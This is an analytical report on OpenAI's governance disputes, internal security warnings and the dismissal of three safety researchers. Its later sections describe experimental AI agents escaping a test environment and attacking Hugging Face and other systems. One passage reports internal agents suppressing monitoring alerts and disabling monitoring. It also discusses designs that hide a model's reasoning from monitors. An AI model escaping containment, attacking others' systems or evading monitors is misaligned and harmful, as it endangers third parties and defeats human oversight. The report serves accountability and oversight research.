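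Microsoft's part in Altman's return remained in dispute. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Satya Nadella had been instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. Nadella testified that he had not demanded the reinstatement. Wang reported that, according to Nadella, Microsoft had sought clarity from the directors and tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary.

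Molo pointed out that Altman led both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman resisted the question for a while, then replied, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was partly for effect, since other directors would also vote on his removal, but it drew attention to how much the two organisations overlap.

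Altman said in a podcast interview that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a kind of governance failure, according to California Insider.

Under cross-examination, Altman also confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion start-up that hopes to supply electricity to OpenAI, according to GeekWire. Financial disclosures in the case valued the stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. He said he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion and fully disclosed his conflicts of interest. Recusal protects a company only if the people who take over the decision know about the conflict and can judge independently, and his answers alone could not establish either condition.

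### A verdict about timing

The jury began deliberating on the morning of 18 May and reached a verdict within two hours. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury accepted the argument that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary but had not sued until the legal deadline had passed. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's finding as her own and dismissed the claims the same day. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

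The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not decide Musk's accusations, according to The Decoder (2026). "There's no finding on breach of charitable trust," Molo told the Daily Journal. The jurors also made no finding on what Altman had told his directors, so neither his supporters nor his critics can cite the result as a judgement on his candour. A verdict for Musk might not have provided one either, because jurors could have found a breach of trust without deciding whether Toner or Altman was right about 2023.

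Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but it is unclear whether he filed the formal notice required to begin an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because the jury had decided a question of fact and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn such findings. Even a successful appeal would mainly revive his claims about the nonprofit.

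The result removed an obstacle to OpenAI's planned stock market listing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) described the trial as damaging to both sides. Altman's reputation suffered, but the court did not order OpenAI to change how its board supervises him.

### How far to trust the testimony

The evidence came out too late for the people who most needed it. Employees had to decide whether to support Altman in November 2023, almost two years before Sutskever gave his deposition. By the time of the trial, Altman had been back in charge for two and a half years and OpenAI had replaced the structure under which the old board dismissed him.

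Sutskever also had no definite memory of showing Murati the finished memo about Altman, though he thought it "possible and likely" that he had. She was the memo's main source, so anyone assessing her testimony would want to know whether she had approved the final version.

Lawyers paid by Musk extracted much of this evidence. He owned a rival AI company and had tried to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. His lawyers chose questions that might help him win and had no reason to bring out facts that favoured Altman. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer complained that Molo's team had given the witness exhibits with passages already highlighted, while her side had received unmarked copies.

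Still, the documents and sworn answers are useful whatever Musk's motives were. A hostile rival has a strong motive to ask difficult questions and enough money to keep asking them. OpenAI's employees had no right to bring this lawsuit, and its new directors had already endorsed Altman. California's attorney general could have pursued the question of OpenAI's charitable purpose, but declined to join Musk's case. OpenAI's lawyers could also question Musk's witnesses, and they showed that the memo included second-hand evidence.

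The witnesses had differing interests. Altman was defending his job, and Brockman was defending a fortune. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats. Murati and Sutskever had each left OpenAI and started a competing AI company, though Sutskever still had a large stake in OpenAI. The four critics' accounts were also not fully independent, because Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had relied partly on Murati.

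Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the trial's scope. She also stopped Molo from questioning Altman about a recent New Yorker profile that dealt largely with his trustworthiness, according to Tech Brew. Such limits keep a trial fair and manageable, but they also mean the record is not a complete investigation of Altman's candour.

### Testimony to the Senate

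Three years before the trial, on 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry. The official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that senators questioned Altman in seven-minute rounds.

Altman told the senators that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release and brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". They had no obvious way to check this at the hearing. Toner later alleged that Altman had given even OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Marcus, who had no access to those processes himself, told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us.'" He wanted independent scientists to examine AI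 systems before their release.

Altman's most disputed answer was about money. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new AI regulator, then pressed him on how much he earned. Altman said he was paid only enough to have health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, Fox News reported. He added that he did the job because he loved it.

Altman did have an indirect interest in OpenAI through a fund run by the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He was a limited partner, or passive investor, in the fund. When Molo confronted him with this in 2026, Altman conceded he had not mentioned it to the Senate. According to AIChief, he said it was "well understood" what being a passive owner of many venture funds meant. Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor".

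Altman's statement was literally accurate, since an investor in a fund does not directly own shares in the companies it backs. But he volunteered it in answer to a question about his pay, and listeners could easily have concluded, wrongly, that he had nothing to gain financially from OpenAI's success. Under the rule in *Bronston*, a prosecutor would have great difficulty building a perjury case on this statement.

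His answer can also be reasonably defended, because the interest seems to have been small and OpenAI disclosed it on its website later in 2023, which would be unusual if he had meant to hide it. The episode matters more for Toner's claim that he presented himself to the board as having no financial interest in OpenAI. If he did say this, it would have been false even without the Startup Fund, although it was defensible to say he had no equity.

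One follow-up question from Kennedy might have produced the admission in 2023. The senators shared limited time and were mostly interested in how to regulate AI, while Molo had hours, a file of evidence and a client who wanted to discredit the witness.

| | Lawsuit | Senate hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Lawyers for each side, within limits set by the judge | Senators, who may want facts, publicity or support for a bill |
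| What they can check answers against | Internal documents and earlier sworn testimony | Mostly public information, unless the committee has obtained records |
| Who can challenge the witness | Opposing lawyers, at length | Senators in short rounds, and other witnesses if a senator calls on them |
| What happens after a false answer | Damage to the case, and possible prosecution for perjury | Public criticism, and possible prosecution |
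| What can come of it | A judgment that binds the parties | New laws, further hearings or nothing |

A committee can question a witness more thoroughly if it issues subpoenas and has its staff prepare questions from internal documents, but it can also choose not to. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 to appear before the Commerce Committee, Fortune (2025) described "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". The hearing focused on competition with China, and Altman warned against ill-considered rules that would slow down American AI. In 2023 he had suggested that the government might require licences for powerful models. A witness may change his mind about policy for good reasons, but senators who want his help to beat China have less incentive to test whether he is being candid.

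On 17 September 2024, the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman in 2023 heard from Toner, from the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, and from former employees of Google and Meta. Toner said her time on OpenAI's board had taught her how fragile a company's internal safeguards are when money is at stake. Saunders said the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

These witnesses wanted to speak, so senators did not have to press them for admissions. At the hearing, they could raise concerns about safety, a subject the trial in Oakland largely excluded, directly with people who could change the law. But OpenAI had no lawyer there to question them, and the senators could not rule on whether the witnesses' accusations against the company were true. Toner faced a stricter test in Musk's lawsuit, where OpenAI's lawyers had the right to cross-examine her.

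## Security warnings inside OpenAI, from 2023 to the Hugging Face breach

Most of the public complaints about Altman's honesty came from executives and directors. Other OpenAI employees had a more practical worry, that the company was doing too little to stop outsiders from stealing its technology and to monitor its own models during tests. They usually told senior people inside the company first. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026, some of those warnings began to look accurate.

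### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team that Sutskever and Leike led. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its main research secrets or its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The memo is not public, and the fullest account of it is his own, from a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

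By that account, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. They evidently pressed management about it, because within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were unhappy with him for going to the board. Human resources then gave him an official warning. He said the person who delivered it told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

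OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information broke the news, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, who said the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that it was news of Q*, a secret reasoning project.

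Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for artificial general intelligence, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. He said sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI, and that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for such systems by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than warned.

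OpenAI rejected that explanation. A spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. The newspaper had reported that a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023, and she said OpenAI had dealt with that incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. This is hard to reconcile with his account, in which the incident came after his memo. He and the company may have meant different incidents.

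The two accounts of the dismissal itself are easier to reconcile. OpenAI may have dismissed him for sharing the document, but considered that serious enough for dismissal only because he already had a warning on file. The company's stated reason would then be true, and the memo would still have led to his dismissal. His version rests largely on his own word, and he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a whistleblower. But he volunteered that he had sent the document outside the company, and conceded that he could have been more diplomatic.

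The warning from human resources matters more for other employees than the dismissal does. If he was reprimanded for writing to directors, that was retaliation, whatever the reason for his dismissal months later. The directors had apparently responded to the memo as a board should, by asking management about it. But a colleague who knew what had happened to him would have hesitated to send them another.

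### Years of complaints about stolen secrets

Other employees shared Aschenbrenner's concern. In November 2026 Reuters reported that staff had begun raising doubts about OpenAI's security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, which AsiaOne reprinted as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), relies on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had taken their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

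Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. The repository was so complicated that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful in it, but AI agents can now search that much material.

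OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The report therefore supports Aschenbrenner's worry about research secrets better than his worry about the weights.

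Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". In October, OpenAI had disclosed that it found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with planting the device. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

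The charge is unproven. If it is true, the document searches closely match the employees' complaint, but tighter control of the code would not have stopped anyone from hiding a recorder in a meeting room. OpenAI can also fairly say that it found the device.

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. By then employees had been complaining for almost four years, and the Hugging Face breach was a month old. The timing suggests that the breach, rather than the complaints, prompted the move, although Sottiaux's reasons are not on record.

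### The emails about monitoring

The warnings that came closest to predicting the breach were from two employees, who emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols as a result. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman revealed the warnings in the New York Times on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries a short version of their story.

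Business Standard dates the emails only to "months before" the breach and does not name the executives. Employees said that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many everyday security decisions and Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the story. This does not establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails. There is also no sign that the warning reached the directors, who could have asked the executives to justify their answer.

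The reporters saw the employees' emails, so this is stronger evidence than the recollections behind the Reuters story. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker, because it comes from two people who may not have known about every precaution elsewhere in the company. They spoke anonymously because they were not authorised to discuss sensitive matters. There is no report that OpenAI punished the employees for the emails.

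Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had initially disregarded them too. They said they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations.

In *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, 杨 (2026) reports a general response from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts immediately when researchers report flaws. Pusateri also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. The two employees did have a channel to top executives, but the answer they received was about the release schedule.

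### The breach, and how well the warnings fit it

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment that was supposed to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted digest of the state's legal complaint. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July. OpenAI and others have since identified similar attacks by its agents, including some on foreign government databases that held health information.

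The employees correctly warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The company then failed to notice hundreds of agents attacking someone else's servers. But as far as published accounts show, the employees did not predict that a model would escape or attack anyone. They were worried about measuring how advanced the models were and about securing them, which could mean either containing the models or protecting them from theft.

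OpenAI has supplied the best evidence that closer monitoring would have helped. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events through them. This is encouraging, but the engineers who built the monitors already knew what had gone wrong. The result also gives little indication of how many false alarms the monitors would raise in an ordinary week, and staff tend to ignore a system that raises too many.

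More monitoring might also have failed. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It is fair to say that the executives turned down a chance to look harder at the problem, but taking it might not have prevented the breach.

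On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the emails and other matters, including OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it wrote to Casar about its security on 31 August, in reply to an earlier letter. Members of Congress learned of the warnings from a newspaper a month after that reply. The omission looks bad, though how bad depends on what Casar had asked. If OpenAI answered only the questions in the letter, it did what Sutskever's lawyer did with his second memo.

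The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight. How much of the pause remained is unclear. OpenAI announced a halt in training on 25 September, but Headwaters Wire reports that California says this ended on 1 October. The letter, written four weeks later, describes training, testing and tool use as still paused. OpenAI may have lifted one restriction and kept others.

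### How an ignored warning can become evidence

A warning that fails to change a company's behaviour can still be used against it later. In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and taken more care. The company's natural defence, that nobody could have expected what happened, is much harder to argue if its executives replied to a warning email months earlier.

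The email can be useful even if its author got the details wrong. A lawyer would offer it to show what the executives had heard, not to prove that the danger was exactly as described, so the rule against hearsay would not normally keep it out.

The legal risk a warning creates also depends on the recipient's rank. To win punitive damages from a corporation in California, a plaintiff must typically prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that an officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded other people's safety or approved of someone else doing so. A warning that stops at a team leader therefore exposes the company to much less risk than one that a top executive has read and answered.

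On the day the Times story appeared, Gary Marcus (2026), who had testified beside Altman in 2023, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued over the attacks. He compared the case to the Ford Pinto. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, after evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable. The emails behind the headline might be very good evidence, unlike the headline itself. But Ford had test results showing a specific defect, whereas the two OpenAI employees had pointed out that nobody was looking closely enough to find one.

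#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance by knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. It also wants the company to give up profits from those practices.

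What OpenAI's executives knew could matter even though these are not negligence claims. Judges consider wilfulness when they set penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. In a 2017 public nuisance case about lead paint, a California appeals court required proof that manufacturers had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint. Internal warnings would also help the state argue that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring were misleading when OpenAI made them. Bonta says OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. The two employees appear to have complained about much the same thing.

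The introduction to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but it does not cite the two employees' emails. Instead, Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. Those signs came from the agents' behaviour, not from staff. The introduction also quotes current and former employees, who saw "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic loss of control. That is a forecast about AI in general and does not show that anyone told OpenAI's executives about a fault in the company's testing.

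Bonta's lawyers may not have had the emails, which employees sent to executives internally. The state served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, in the same week as the Times story. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the case reaches discovery, the state can demand the emails, the replies and any evidence of what the executives did next.

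Six days after filing suit, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). California's claims do not depend on Delaware's duty of oversight, but the emails could also help a stockholder who sued OpenAI's officers for breaching that duty.

The state's claims remain allegations, and OpenAI says it has been singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems, although 杨 reports that OpenAI had the most incidents. OpenAI says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It denies stonewalling and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

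#### Allowing for hindsight

After the breach, reporters looked for ignored warnings and found some, but they had no comparable reason to look for warnings about things that never happened. Suppose OpenAI's staff send executives 100 safety warnings in a year, and three describe something that later goes wrong. After an incident, the public hears about those three and concludes that the executives ignored people who saw what was coming. But when the warnings arrived, the executives had no way of knowing which three of the 100 mattered. The real figures are unknown for OpenAI and all of its rivals.

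Courts have a rough test for judging such decisions without hindsight. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. To take invented figures, if better monitoring would cost OpenAI $10 million in delays and an escape would do $2 billion of damage, the monitoring would be worth having whenever the chance of an escape was above 0.5 per cent, so a warning could deserve attention even if it was probably wrong.

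Of the factors in the formula, the executives' reported reply addressed the drawbacks of waiting but apparently not the chance of harm. They could have told the two employees that existing monitoring was adequate, or that the risk was too small to justify a delay. Either answer might have been reasonable given what they knew that spring or summer.

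## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had disregarded warnings about monitoring. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but they say the company used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

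The newspaper story is very unlikely to have prompted the dismissals, because OpenAI's security team had already called the three researchers into meetings in September. This detail comes from *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni both studied whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent writes that it plans to use a stolen password, a person or a second model reading along can stop it. This works only while the model does its important reasoning in words that reflect what it is really doing. A developer can lose this ability, which researchers call monitorability, by changing how it trains a model or by adopting a design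 that does more reasoning in internal numbers nobody can read.

After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, who came from Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why its Astra models had become harder to monitor. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group OpenAI asked to investigate.

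Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. He worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. A developer has little reason to make that commitment alone, because a design that hides a model's reasoning may also improve its performance.

Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, then led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which hundreds of her colleagues used in a petition about the speed of AI development.

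The three researchers had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its systems open to outside scrutiny, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their campaign gave the company a possible motive for dismissing them, but it also meant that they talked to outsiders more than most employees did and so had more chances to break a confidentiality rule.

### What OpenAI has said

On the day of the dismissals, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct.

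The three published their letter on 8 October. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In the statement, the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

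OpenAI gave the same reason both times, which counts slightly in its favour, since an employer that invents a reason often changes it under pressure. But neither statement identified the information, the rule or the recipient. OpenAI may have had good reasons to omit these details. Describing a secret to prove that someone shared it would spread it further, and detailed accusations against named people could lead to a defamation suit.

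Still, outsiders were left in much the same position as in November 2023, when the old board accused Altman without giving an example.

### The allegations and the answers

#### The article about Astra

The investigation reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, then a new OpenAI model. Astra's design reportedly improved performance while making the model's reasoning less visible. Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that Bloomberg instead described at least some of the information as concerning the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

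The three researchers deny being the article's source and say they do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on agreements between companies to limit unmonitorable designs. This is plausible, since rivals negotiating such limits need to trust one another to be discreet. But an employee might also have leaked the design out of alarm about it.

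OpenAI has not publicly accused them of being the source. Its investigators may have looked for one breach and found others, which would explain why the company's stated reason for dismissing them is so broad.

#### Korbak's contact with METR

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Forlini reported that OpenAI, in its account to Fortune, did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

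His reply does not fully answer the complaint as he reports it, which was about how he talked to METR, not whether he did. The three give a better answer in their letter, where they write that internal policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they then stood. If so, the dispute may be about whether a rule existed on the day he sent a particular message. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reference to "clear policies", unless the company meant older rules that still applied.

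#### Balesni's work with other companies

Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed him for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations". According to the letter, he discussed his work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The directors, executives and managers he dealt with could confirm or deny much of this. Even if they confirm it, support for a project is not permission to share every document connected with it. Balesni also had to judge for himself which details were sensitive, as Aschenbrenner had with the document he sent to outside researchers.

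#### Wang's access to an executive's email

Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Messages to her and to the executive appeared together in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

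If that account is complete, it is hard to see why OpenAI dismissed her. She reported a mistake promptly, and a company that punishes people for doing so will hear about fewer mistakes. OpenAI may have evidence of something else, such as more messages she opened or passed on. Her case also does not fit well with the theory that OpenAI was punishing contact with outside groups, because the reason OpenAI gave her involved no outsider.

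#### The check of personal phones

In September OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly found that they had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Constantin says all three had the setting on, but Free Press Journal reports that only some of them exchanged the messages with an outside researcher.

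Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who work with sensitive material often use them so that less can be read on a stolen phone, and Sutskever sent his memo to the directors by disappearing email because he worried about leaks. But an employer investigating a leak can reasonably object if staff discuss work without leaving a record. Automatic deletion may also have removed messages that would have cleared the three researchers.

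The content of the messages matters much more. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Nolan reported that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood access for six days after the Hugging Face breach, so contact with Redwood was not in itself improper. The reports do not establish whether the chats with Greenblatt were part of that work.

#### The rumour about a board memo

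The three also complained of rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They said that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them and that they believed the rumours rested on a mistaken assumption. The phrase could refer to a confidential board document that someone gave to outsiders, which would support OpenAI's account, or to a memo that staff wrote to the directors, which might suggest retaliation. The rumour should carry almost no weight either way, because the best public source for it is a denial by the people it concerns.

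### Evidence that would decide the matter

Most of the disagreement is about facts that somebody could check.

| Open question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Did the three give OpenAI's secrets to outsiders? | Surviving messages and files, and what Greenblatt and METR received |
| Did Korbak break a rule that existed at the time? | Dated versions of the policies, and his instructions for the METR investigation |
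| Had anyone approved what Balesni shared? | His exchanges with managers, executives and directors |
| Was Wang's access to the email accidental? | Email logs, her requests to IT, and her message to the executive |
| Did their views on safety influence the decision? | Messages among the people who decided to dismiss them, and OpenAI's treatment of others who broke the same rules |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Greenblatt and METR could describe what they received, although confidentiality agreements might limit what METR can disclose. Discovery in a lawsuit could produce the rest, but it is unclear whether any of the three researchers has taken legal action.

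The three researchers addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a model's release, and to two advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. These bodies could also investigate. The committee could ask for the investigation file and interview the researchers.

### Was it whistleblowing?

Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had already questioned OpenAI about its security, said the dismissals looked like "firing whistleblowers". At the time, nobody had publicly established what the three researchers had shared or with whom. The researchers offer a different defence, that their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs.

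Only some of the researchers' conduct amounts to reporting a danger to someone who could act on it. Korbak's conversations with METR were cooperation, because they were part of an investigation that OpenAI had requested. The three came much closer to reporting a danger when they campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, because they were warning colleagues who could change the designs.

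If any of them gave Greenblatt confidential details, the disclosure would be harder to classify. An outside researcher can analyse or publicise a danger but cannot make OpenAI do anything. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. Nolan reported that Bullock withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right.

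OpenAI could therefore be right that the prohibited sharing was not whistleblowing and still have retaliated against the three researchers for their internal advocacy. It could also have dismissed them only for breaking its rules, even though they had raised real concerns.

Their letter is the clearest act of whistleblowing in the case, but it came after the dismissals and so cannot have caused them. They warned that monitorability was getting worse and that OpenAI and its competitors should not adopt designs that would reduce it further. They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

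They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment. Outsiders will be able to judge that claim by whether METR and other evaluators get the promised access and how much they can publish.

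### Why secrecy can also be a safety measure

OpenAI said in its public statement that its work required "a high degree of trust", ABC News reported. The company gave only a brief argument for this, but the case for it is strong.

If the reports about Astra's design are right, the secret is dangerous to share, because a competitor might copy a technique that improves performance by making a model's reasoning less visible. The industry would then have more models that nobody can monitor. Employees had also complained for years that OpenAI did too little to protect its research from theft. A company can hardly tighten security while letting each researcher, however well-intentioned, decide which secrets are safe to share.

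Safety staff also depend on being trusted, because they need to see unreleased models, embarrassing test results and unfinished plans. If executives expect those details to reach outsiders, they may stop inviting safety researchers to decision-making meetings. The researchers would then know less about the risks they are supposed to reduce.

Outside evaluators are useful because they can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not discuss, but they cannot do this if their contacts inside the company are afraid to answer questions. Strict rules and open cooperation can coexist if staff know in advance what they may share and who can approve an exception. The three researchers say they lacked that clarity, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. If OpenAI published the relevant rules, without the secrets they protect, outsiders could better judge who is right.

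### The chilling effect, and how to measure it

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet about things they are allowed to say because they fear punishment. The three wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the previous week. Wang warned that staff who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

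The claim is plausible but poorly supported. The three no longer worked at OpenAI when they made it, so they were relying on what colleagues had told them or on their own inferences. Staff may also have been afraid before the dismissals. Kokotajlo had complained of a chilling effect on risk research two years earlier, and he told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture began before the 2023 boardroom crisis.

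OpenAI presumably wants to frighten people out of leaking, but the dismissals do harm if they also make staff afraid to say things they are allowed to say. That could happen even if the company was right about all three researchers, because their colleagues cannot see exactly what they did wrong and may avoid anything similar.

A simple way to look for such an effect would be to count the concerns that staff raise through internal channels, but the count would be hard to interpret. It could fall because people are afraid or because there are fewer problems, and it could rise because the dismissals made staff more worried about safety. METR could track how often OpenAI's employees contact it and how fully they answer, though a new approval process might slow those contacts even if no one is afraid.

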